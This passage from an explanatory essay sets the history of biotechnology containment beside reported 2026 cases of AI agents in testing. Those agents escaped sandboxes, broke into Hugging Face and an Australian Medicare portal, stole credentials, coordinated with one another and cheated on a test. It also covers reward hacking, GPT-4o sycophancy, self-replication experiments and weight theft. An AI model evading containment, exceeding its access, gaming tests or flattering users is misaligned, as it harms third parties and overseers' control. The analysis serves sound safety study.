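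Monsanto worked on detection, which had been a weak point of laboratory containment. The company engineered a *Pseudomonas* strain to turn blue in a laboratory dish, fluoresce and survive a particular antibiotic. These traits would not stop the bacterium from spreading, but researchers could use them to identify it in field samples and measure how far it had travelled.

### Regulating the product in the United States

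While the ice-minus case was in the courts, the US government was deciding who should oversee future releases. The result was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). A White House working group had concluded that the laws already covering food, drugs and pesticides were mostly adequate for engineered versions of the same things, with some extra requirements for microbes. Existing laws could take effect faster than a new one, and engineered products had so many uses that the group could see no single law to cover them all.

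Which U.S. agency regulated a product depended on how the product would be used. The Food and Drug Administration regulated food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture regulated plants, animals and plant pests, and the EPA regulated microbial pesticides and most other microbes intended for release into the environment. When two agencies had jurisdiction, one usually led. NIH kept its guidelines for laboratory research, but other agencies took over more of the decisions about field experiments.

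Under the framework, a developer had to satisfy the relevant agency that a product was safe for its intended use before selling it. An engineered bacterium could therefore face quite different reviews depending on whether a company wanted to use it to make a drug in a vat or spray it on strawberries. The NIH Guidelines had instead based review on the experiment.

The framework also used some rough proxies for risk. Manufacturers had to notify the EPA before making a microbe that combined genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). If the material came from within one genus and no source caused disease, they only had to file an informational report. The Department of Agriculture's authority over an engineered plant depended heavily on whether it contained genetic material from a plant pest. This test was convenient because a law on plant pests already existed, but it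 had little to do with whether the plant would spread. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over a weedkiller-tolerant lawn grass because the developer had used no plant pest material to make it.

Jasanoff and her co-authors see the framework as continuing Asilomar's narrow focus, because it regulated finished products and left the research behind them largely free of oversight beyond the laboratory rules. It also made nobody responsible for deciding whether a type of product was worth having. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that communities around Boston's biotechnology companies raised that question, along with others that went well beyond the hazards on the agenda in 1975.

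### Two laws in Europe

The European Community (now the European Union) regulated engineered organisms differently depending on whether they were contained. On the same day in April 1990, it adopted one directive for contained use and another for deliberate release. The current versions are Directive 2009/41/EC on contained use and Directive 2001/18/EC on deliberate release.

| | Contained use (2009/41/EC) | Deliberate release (2001/18/EC) |
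|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Specific containment measures limit contact with people and the environment | No such measures are in place |
| Organisms | Engineered microbes | Engineered organisms of any kind, apart from humans |
| Risk assessment | Puts the work in one of four classes, each with its own containment | Looks at the organism, the release and the receiving environment, case by case |
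| Permission | Notice to the national authority; written consent for the two highest classes | Written consent for each trial, and a separate consent for sale |
| Follow-up | Regular review of the containment measures | Monitoring after release; consent to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal |

The first directive closely resembles the system of 1975. The second had to manage uncertainty differently, so it uses the step-by-step principle. A developer gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, moving to the next step only if the results so far show that it is safe. An engineered crop might go from a greenhouse to a small isolated plot, then to larger trials in several places, and only then to farmers.

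Before a trial, the applicant has to assess whether the organism could persist or invade, pass its genes to wild relatives, or harm other species. The national authority consults the public and normally decides within 90 days. It can change the conditions or end the trial if new evidence of risk appears. Consent for sale covers the whole EU, so governments that disliked engineered crops looked for safety grounds to block them. In 2015 the EU changed the law to let countries ban the cultivation of an approved crop for other reasons, such as land use or farming policy. Lawmakers had taken a quarter of a century to recognise some of the objections that Asilomar had left out.

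Under the step-by-step principle, each release is an experiment that informs the next. This works if a small trial predicts the effects of a large one, and if the developer can still stop after a bad result. Neither condition held for an engineered grass in Oregon.

### The grass that got away

Golf courses use creeping bentgrass, a fine turf grass, for their greens. The lawn-care company Scotts, working with Monsanto, engineered a version that could tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, so that greenkeepers could spray weeds without killing the turf. In 2002 growers planted about 160 hectares of it for seed in central Oregon, inside a control area meant to keep it away from other grass-seed farms. Bentgrass was hard to confine because it lives for years, spreads by creeping stems, has tiny seeds and releases its pollen on the wind, and because it had wild relatives nearby.

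Lidia Watrud and colleagues at the EPA placed test plants at various distances from the fields and checked their seedlings for the new gene. In 2004 they reported finding it up to 21 kilometres away, although most of the pollen transfer had occurred within about two. Earlier studies of small plots had traced bentgrass pollen for only a few hundred metres. The grass was the same, but a large field sheds far more pollen than a small plot, so researchers are much more likely to detect very rare long-distance transfers, just as ten litres of a weakened bacterium leave more survivors than a millilitre.

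Wind also scattered the seed. By 2006 EPA scientists had found engineered plants established up to 3.8 kilometres outside the control area. That year, three years after production ended and a clean-up began, Maria Zapiola and colleagues at Oregon State University tested 585 bentgrass plants around the old fields and found that 62% tolerated glyphosate. Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a civil penalty of $500,000, and it never put the grass on the market. In 2017 the Department of Agriculture stopped regulating the grass.

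The damage was modest. Farmers and irrigation districts now have a weed along their ditches that the usual weedkiller does not kill. But the trial clearly failed to confine the gene, and nobody has been able to recall it, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model. The case also shows that when an organism can reproduce, a penalty for letting it escape cannot replace a barrier that keeps it in.

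### Organisms built to spread

Biologists build gene drives to spread, whereas the developer of the bentgrass wanted its gene to stay where it was. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against mosquitoes that transmit malaria, either by making them unable to carry the parasite or by reducing their numbers.

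An animal has two copies of most chromosomes and passes one of each pair to each offspring. In one common design, the gene drive sits on one copy and makes an enzyme that cuts the matching place on the other. The cell repairs the cut using the first copy as a template, which copies the drive onto the second. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it.

Suppose that 1% of the relevant chromosomes in a population carry a drive, that the copying always works, that carriers are as healthy as the rest and that animals mate at random. A chromosome without the drive reaches the next generation only through an animal with no drive on either copy. The share of chromosomes without the drive is therefore squared in each generation:

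share without the drive after *n* generations = 0.99^(2ⁿ)

The share is about 8% after eight generations and less than 1% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on health would still be at about 1%, apart from random drift. Real drives are slower and less reliable because the copying sometimes fails, some drives harm their carriers, and populations evolve resistance to them.

The containment calculations of the 1970s relied partly on the small chance that an organism that survived outside the laboratory would spread. Gene drives are meant to raise that chance close to one. This makes laboratory containment more important, because a few escaped insects might be enough to start the spread. NIH (2024) clarified the minimum containment requirements for laboratory work on gene-drive organisms and added to the responsibilities of institutional biosafety committees and safety officers.

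The step-by-step principle is hard to apply to gene drives because a trial in one village could spread across a region. Biologists can work in large cages or on remote islands, and some have designed drives that eventually stop spreading. In a "daisy-chain" drive, each part helps the next one to spread but nothing helps the first, so the first part becomes rarer over the generations and the others eventually stop spreading too. A drive like that would give regulators something closer to an ordinary field trial, provided that it did not mutate into one that kept spreading.

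### The search for levels without walls

In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, scientists and others met again in California for a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. One of its five themes was "biotechnologies beyond conventional containment". John Marken, who organised it with Richard Murray, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that much of the thinking after 1975 equated physical containment with safety, and that this no longer necessarily applies when organisms are meant to be released.

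By then, release was no longer new. In Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the bioscientist Jonathan Silberg cited nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres of American farmland and engineered bacteria that helped clean up a phenol spill in Estonia in 1989.

Silberg also described an idea from the working groups for environmental safety levels, a counterpart to laboratory biosafety levels for organisms intended for release into soil or water. The comparison is hard to carry through because biosafety levels specify the doors, cabinets and practices used to contain an organism, and an open field has no equivalent. An environmental level would have to depend on other factors, such as how long the organism persists, how readily its genes move, whether anyone can track it and what could be done if it caused problems.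 One of the summit's 27 "entreaties", or written appeals, begins this work by listing properties for judging hazards, how measurable they are and how to reduce them, across many kinds of organism. An entreaty needed the endorsement of only a tenth of those attending, so its adoption does not show the near-unanimity of 1975.

Tucholski (2026) reaches a similar position on synthetic cells, which range from chemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to cells with whole genomes. Tucholski argues that rules based on an organism's name or a DNA sequence fit them badly, and that oversight should consider a system's properties, its intended use and where people will deploy it.

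NIH, by contrast, has concentrated on the laboratory. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft biosafety policy to replace its Guidelines, first issued in 1976. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover biomedical research in laboratory settings that poses a known or potential risk to human health. It would expand laboratory oversight to include natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions as well as engineered organisms, but would cover less outside the laboratory. The current Guidelines cover plants and microbes for environmental clean-up, as NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) noted in June, while the draft leaves out engineered plants.

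The draft still matches containment to risk. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), local committees could lower containment for work with moderately dangerous agents on their own authority, but an initial request to lower it for more dangerous agents would still go to NIH. Institutions would have to tell NIH about any release that might put the community at risk, and post all their incident reports, including minor ones, on a public website. The comment period ended on 19 October. If NIH adopts the draft as it stands, the agency, which banned deliberate release in 1976, will no longer oversee engineered plants even in greenhouses, and only the product regulators will oversee those planted in fields.

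## Can an AI system do harm before it is released?

In June and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still training and testing broke into other organisations' computers, including those of the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. No customer was using the models at the time, so these break-ins are clear counterexamples to the claim that AI hazards arise only once a model is in use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had argued against that claim about eighteen months earlier, when there was much less evidence.

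### METR's argument

In January 2025 METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. It observed that AI companies' safety policies, along with its own past work, concentrated on testing models before the public could use them. Manufacturers likewise crash-test cars and run trials of medical devices before release, because the main danger is to the people who use the product. This approach would suit AI well if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

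Somebody could steal an unreleased model, or an employee could misuse it before anyone outside the company knew it existed. The model, acting as an agent, might also pursue a goal nobody had given it, and sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company or recruit human supporters. METR added that the danger from the model itself could arise even during training.

Testing before release misses these dangers mostly because it comes too late. If a company trains a model in March, gives it to its engineers in April and tests it for danger in June, the test can't prevent anything that happened before June. Testing also doesn't make the weights harder to steal, whenever it is done. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the very least before widespread internal use, and to put more effort into monitoring, securing weights and telling the public what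 they were doing. It still thought tests before release were necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from abusing a model.

METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from use by withdrawing a model from customers and revoking its staff's access. But the weights remain after training stops, so they can still be stolen. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before deployment.

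In early 2025, this concern rested mostly on reasoning about what models might do. The three incidents below are evidence only for the third danger, because none of them began with a thief or a disloyal employee.

### Three escapes in 2026

AI companies train and test models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's models escaped repeatedly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest escape. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the company's statement on the escape in September.

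| | Medicare, June | Hugging Face, July | Public chatbot, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Internal training and evaluation | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Training and testing |
| What the agents reached | A statistics portal holding public and non-public data | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and part of OpenAI's research systems | A chatbot, through limited internet access |
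| Known harm | Unauthorised access; no evidence that it extended to patient records | Theft of credentials, private code and some private data | None reported |
| Breach to detection | Up to 54 days | Eight days | Apparently the same day |
| Detection to shutdown | None to time: OpenAI found the breach in records of past runs | Began the same day | Apparently the same day; the pause lasted until 1 October |

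AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and looked for answers elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that thousands of agents had found a way out of the sandbox and that hundreds had taken part in the attack.

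The figure of eight days to detection makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed incidents of this kind by the end of that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI began shutting the agents down almost eight weeks after 26 May.

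Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

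The agents were trying to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 on the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. METR had imagined models that sabotage research or recruit supporters. Cheating on a test may be harder to rule out, though it sounds less sinister, because any task that is too difficult could lead a model to do the same.

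OpenAI's investigation also suggests that a model can be more dangerous before release than after. Training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. For example, one agent told to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. The models under test also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When the company later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

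Unlike an agent in a hacking test with the safeguards removed, the agent in the Medicare case had a harmless assignment, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it had "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The agents' unauthorised activity that month involved four Australian public bodies in all. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), confirmed that the models were in internal training and evaluation at the time.

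OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but did not write to the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it until the following afternoon. The agency's staff needed several more days to confirm the weakness was real.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task escaped its sandbox by finding a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The escape did little or no damage, but OpenAI had announced stronger sandboxes only a month earlier, after pausing some training for two weeks in late July and early August to improve them. On the day of the escape, it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn noted that the research firm Transluce had also found signs that an OpenAI agent might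 have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the July attack that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure during internal use. The company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then suspended access when the model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. This is close to what METR had predicted, except that OpenAI had run the tests before the internal use and they still missed the problem. Earlier testing would not have been enough without better tests.

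### Accidents in biological laboratories

Biologists have been counting their accidents for much longer. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike published a survey of 3,921 laboratory infections, 164 of them fatal, and could trace fewer than one in five to a known accident. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, writing in The Lancet Microbe, found reports from 2000 to 2021 of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. Both counts are probably too low, since many infections go unrecognised or unpublished. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) still describes accidental releases as a serious vulnerability.

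Most laboratory infections don't spread beyond the person who caught them, but some do. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a research institute in Beijing, probably because researchers had failed to kill a batch of it completely before moving it to a less secure room. Nine people fell ill, including a nurse who had treated one of the researchers, and one of the nine died.

The best-documented escape of an animal disease from a laboratory happened at Pirbright in southern England in 2007. A government research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared a site and both worked with foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. In early August a farmer a few kilometres away reported sick cattle. The cattle had a strain from the 1960s that no longer circulated in animals but that both laboratories kept.

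Investigators could not prove how the virus had escaped. They thought live virus from vaccine production had most likely leaked from old drains on its way to the final treatment plant. Heavy rain had flooded the site in July, and lorries from building work had then probably carried contaminated mud onto the road past the first farm. The institute owned the drains, Merial sent most of the virus down them, and the parties had argued for years about who should pay for repairs.

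The government lifted its restrictions on 8 September, thinking the outbreak was over. Four days later a vet found the disease on another farm. In the end, eight farms had infected animals, and the official review put the cost at £47 million to the government and up to £100 million to the livestock industry.

Outsiders raised the alarm at both Pirbright and Hugging Face, and the people running the containment had to trace the damage back to its source. Earlier warnings about Pirbright's drains and OpenAI's agents had gone unheeded. Once the virus escaped, it kept spreading independently of the laboratory, but OpenAI's agents were still running on OpenAI's computers while they acted on other people's, so the company could end the attack by stopping them. Stopping them would not work if the model's weights had also left the company's computers.

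Counts of AI escapes and pathogen escapes measure different things. EconoTimes reported in November that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. Blacksell and colleagues found 16 pathogen escapes worldwide in 22 years. An AI escape can be as minor as a question to a chatbot, while a pathogen escape usually appears in the literature only if it has infected somebody. A fairer comparison might be with the reports that American laboratories must file when one of the most dangerous pathogens or toxins gets past its primary barrier. They filed about 200 a year in the late 2010s, and almost none of these releases made anyone ill.

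Laboratories and AI companies also follow different reporting rules. Laboratories have to report those releases even when they do no harm. Booth noted that the new laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the escapes of 2026 came near that threshold. The public knows about them largely because OpenAI chose to look for them and publish what it found, so a company that looked less hard would have fewer to report.

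### Rasmussen's satire

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retold the year's AI news as a series of virus leaks. "Lab 1" leaks a new virus that infects a competing laboratory, and admits it only because the competitor is about to report it. Lab 1's viruses escape again and infect the government of Australia. "Lab 2" has its own leaks while boasting about how dangerous its viruses are, and two more laboratories join in. Between episodes, an imaginary member of the public reacts, first suggesting an investigation and eventually insisting that these people should not be regulating themselves.

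The joke works because the reactions are reasonable. If a virology institute had lost control of its viruses, announced improvements and lost control again a month later, few people would let it decide when to resume work. Rasmussen's readers would also have known that AI companies often warn about the dangers of biology.

The satire is a less reliable guide to the size of the risk. Its viruses "infect" their victims, which suggests that they multiply there and spread to others, but the agents did not copy themselves onto Medicare's computers. Rasmussen also contrasts the AI industry with a profession that follows the law and is not allowed to take catastrophic risks. But Pirbright's drains leaked even though it was a licensed site under government inspection. Regulation did give investigators the power to find out why, and inspectors could stop the work until the drains were fixed.

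### When the hazard looks for gaps

The virus at Pirbright escaped passively, and it would probably have stayed on the site if the drainpipes had been sound or July had been dry. An AI agent can examine its surroundings, try one way out after another and remember what it has learned. Its risk of escape therefore has to be calculated differently, because the calculations of the 1970s were based on each barrier having a more or less fixed chance of failing.

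Suppose that a sandbox has three barriers, and that each one stops 99 attempts in 100. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that one run gets through all three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Now suppose that an agent that gets past the first barrier finds something there that helps with the next, such as a password, so that the second and third barriers each fail half the time:

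0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = one in 400

Each barrier still works as well as before when tested alone, but the sandbox as a whole is 2,500 times more likely to fail. Over 1,000 separate runs, the chance of at least one escape rises from about 0.1% to 92%.

These numbers are invented, but the July attack followed the same pattern. Agents that broke into one system found credentials there that opened others. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone, but they found a place to leave messages and helped each other. An agent that discovered a gap could tell the rest. After that, the next agent's chance of getting through rose from one in 400 or one in a million to close to certain, until somebody closed the gap.

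Bacteria do something a little like this when they pass each other plasmids, and natural selection is also a kind of search, since it preserves mutations that happen to work. But mutations arise at random, whereas the agents could read documentation, guess where a weakness might be and test the guess.

AI agents may respond to a repair by finding another way out, which a virus does not do. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a route they had used, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. According to OpenAI's timeline, the service was working again by 8 July, and agents regained access to the internet by another method that same day.

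The chance of failure also depended on what the agents were doing. OpenAI found that the agents behind the attack had used an exceptional amount of reasoning, and that some of them took greater risks the longer they worked. A sandbox that holds a model through an hour of easy problems might therefore fail during a week of impossible ones. A survival rate measured in the laboratory for chi-1776 could at least apply to the next flask of the same strain. OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox before the attack, but such a result is weak evidence of how well the sandbox will hold the next model, which will probably be better at finding gaps.

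Experts disagree about how effective stronger barriers can be. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". But Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI had never truly sealed the sandbox, because it was connected to another service. Nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, thought that companies should improve their containment but also prepare for even the best practices to fail.

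Khlaaf's point matters for the calculation because a model that searches well enough could still get past a barrier that stops 99 attempts in 100, but it cannot use a cable that is not there. After September, OpenAI cut live internet access from its frontier training and had teams of its own models look for ways out. This tests the barriers against a search, but it can only reveal weaknesses that those models are able to find.

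Other safeguards act on the model itself rather than its containment. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured with its usual public safeguards is the closest parallel here to using a weakened bacterium, because the model became much less inclined to attack. Even without those safeguards, some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. But a few refusals don't help much if hundreds of other agents continue, and some agents that hesitated went ahead once another agent told them to.

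Monitoring might do more, because agents, unlike escaped bacteria, leave records of what they do and often of their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Monitoring is also not necessarily independent of the other barriers, since the secrets the agents read in July included credentials for the company's own cybersecurity monitoring tool.

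### How much comfort the limited harm should give

People who think AI risk lies mainly in use can reply that none of this did much damage. Nobody died, Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any patient's records. The July attack cost far less than the outbreak at Pirbright. Customers and criminals have surely done much more harm so far with released models, through fraud for example.

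Much of this reply is true. The incidents show that AI can be dangerous before release, but not how much of the total danger arises then. Carelessness also partly explains them. OpenAI left its test models without the protections it gave customers, did not monitor them, and ignored some early signs, so a more careful company would have had fewer escapes.

But the damage was small partly because of where the agents happened to go. They were looking for test answers and medical statistics, which took them to a website for AI developers and a statistics portal. Booth pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A developer has little control over whose computers a model will reach if the model pursues whatever might help with its task.

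The good outcome in the 1970s does not support the reply either. NIH relaxed its rules because the evidence about K12 was reassuring. AI models, however, have already escaped and gained unauthorised access several times, and they are getting better at both. If containment should match the estimated risk, as Berg and colleagues proposed, this record is a reason to tighten it.

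## What counts as releasing an AI model, and can a release be undone?

People call a model deployed when customers can use it through an app, which gives them only its answers, and also when anyone can download its weights, which gives them the model itself. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, training data and code. In one mixed arrangement, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

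For containment, releases differ mainly in what leaves the developer and whether the developer intended it to. Someone might steal or copy the weights. The developer might host the model, so that it affects the outside world while the weights stay with the developer. Or the developer might publish the weights. Each case has a rough counterpart in biology.

| | Theft or unauthorised copying | Hosted use | Open-weight release |
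|---|---|---|---|
| Closest biological case | Escape from a laboratory | Bacteria making insulin in a closed fermenter | Release in a field |
| What leaves | The weights | Answers and actions | The weights |
| Who can change the model | The thief, and the developer for its own copy | The provider | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Who can watch its use | The thief | The provider | Whoever runs each copy |
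| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, unless the police find every copy | The provider | Nobody |

The break-ins of 2026 fall between theft and hosted use, because OpenAI kept control of the weights but had not meant its agents to reach anyone.

### Stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while others have made no public commitment. Data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and some of the necessary improvements, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

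The theft of a model resembles a laboratory escape because the developer loses control of it without deciding to release it. But a virus leaks by accident, whereas a thief picks the most valuable model and may want to keep it secret, so a stolen model could stay in one building for years. It could also be more dangerous there than with the developer, since the thief can remove its safeguards and has no customers or reputation to lose.

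Weights are also much bulkier than bacteria, which makes them easier to contain. A large model in 2026 can have 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, copying them over a connection that carries a billion bits per second takes:

2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds, or about six hours

If the company limits outgoing traffic from those servers to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes 26 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice it. The limit works a little like the filter on a laboratory's exhaust, because it slows any theft over the network, whether by a person or by the model itself. It doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, and it doesn't contain the model's answers, which are small enough to pass through easily.

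### Hosted models and the insulin fermenter

Drug companies can make insulin by growing engineered bacteria in closed tanks. They break the bacteria open and purify the protein, so patients get the drug without coming into contact with a live engineered organism. A hosted AI model looks similar, since customers receive only its output.

The comparison fails because insulin is a single, well-understood substance. The manufacturer can test every batch, and a patient cannot ask the tank for something else. A hosted model produces new output for each request and delivers it within seconds, usually before any person has checked it. Most requests are harmless, but one might be for a program that breaks into other people's computers. Nobody can regrow the bacteria from a vial of insulin, but a rival can train a new model on a hosted model's answers. This process, called distillation, copies some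 of the model's abilities without access to its weights.

The provider keeps a lot of control and can use it to withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI showed in April 2025.

On 24 April OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's messages. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike the bentgrass in Oregon, the update could be withdrawn, and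 users did not have to do anything.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had favoured agreeable answers. The trial had much the same weakness because it also relied on whether people liked the model. A bigger trial would have helped with the bentgrass, but it might still have missed the sycophancy, since people often enjoy flattery.

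Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. If a user resigned on Saturday because the model had praised a foolish business plan, the rollback on Tuesday did not restore the job. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the update and it had led one in a million to do something harmful, 500 people would have done so within a week. OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

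A provider also has to notice a fault before it can act on it. OpenAI took about two days to respond to the flattery, even though it was fairly obvious. If a model wrote code with a subtle security flaw, customers might use that code for months before anyone found the flaw, and the code would still be in their products after the provider withdrew the model. Recall limits how long a hosted model can do harm, but it works best for harms that people notice quickly and that stop once the provider withdraws the model.

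### Why nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two stages. On 23 October 2026 it offered the model as a hosted service, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gave 4 November as the deadline for releasing the full weights. The company kept to that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face for anyone to run independently. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model as OpenAI withdrew its update. After that, it could withdraw only its own hosted version.

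If Moonshot now discovered a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to delete the original files. Bengio and colleagues think such removals significantly hinder casual misuse, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep it or post it elsewhere. They also don't have to install the correction, and anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would avoid doing so. Products that other companies had built on the model would keep the flaw until each company replaced the model.

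Any protection meant to stay with the weights therefore has to be built into them before publication. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot tried to provide such protection by cutting hacking data.

The model's size still allows some practical control. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so just storing them would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Very few people own that much hardware, and many users will presumably go through companies that run the model for them. Those companies can monitor their customers and cut some of them off, but a customer turned away by one can try another. Size allows less control over smaller open-weight models, which run on a single chip.

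An open-weight release is like planting an engineered crop, except that a grower can start with a small plot, while published weights are available across much of the world on the first day. Moonshot's twelve days of hosting were the closest equivalent to a small plot, but the company could not learn from them what people would do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards. A crop is harder to control in another way, because its pollen spreads on its own, while a model file does nothing until somebody runs it.

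### Could a model keep itself going?

A bacterium needs only food and suitable surroundings to reproduce. A model's weights are more like a freeze-dried culture in a vial. They can be stored for a very long time, but somebody has to supply chips and electricity and start the program to run the model.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a copied weight file is identical to the original, so a model that spreads by copying does not evolve. Unlike a bacterium burdened with a foreign gene, it doesn't decline over the generations, and it doesn't become hardier unless somebody alters it. People may stop using Kimi K3.1 Pro when they have something better, but in ten years the old copies will work as well as they do now, if there is hardware to run them.

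The difference between microbes and models would shrink if a model could find computers and set up copies of itself without human help. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models in 2025 and found that several of the skills required were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a machine to starting a working copy of a model on it. A version of Anthropic's Claude from May 2025 succeeded in 6% of attempts and a version from February 2026 in 81%. Both were installing an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. The best open-weight model copied itself in 33% of attempts. These figures leave out attempts in which a model refused, and every target had an easy security flaw and no other defences.

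In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported a newer result from Anthropic. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread a small model to all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. They concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as television boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the test's limits. The simulated devices had an open connection that needed no password, and GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. His objection is fair for this test but has less force against the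 open-weight results from Air and colleagues, in which each copy ran on the machine it had just taken over.

Even so, a population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Air and colleagues let copies of one model attack further machines, and these succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, the average number of attempts a copy needs to replace itself is:

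1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17 attempts

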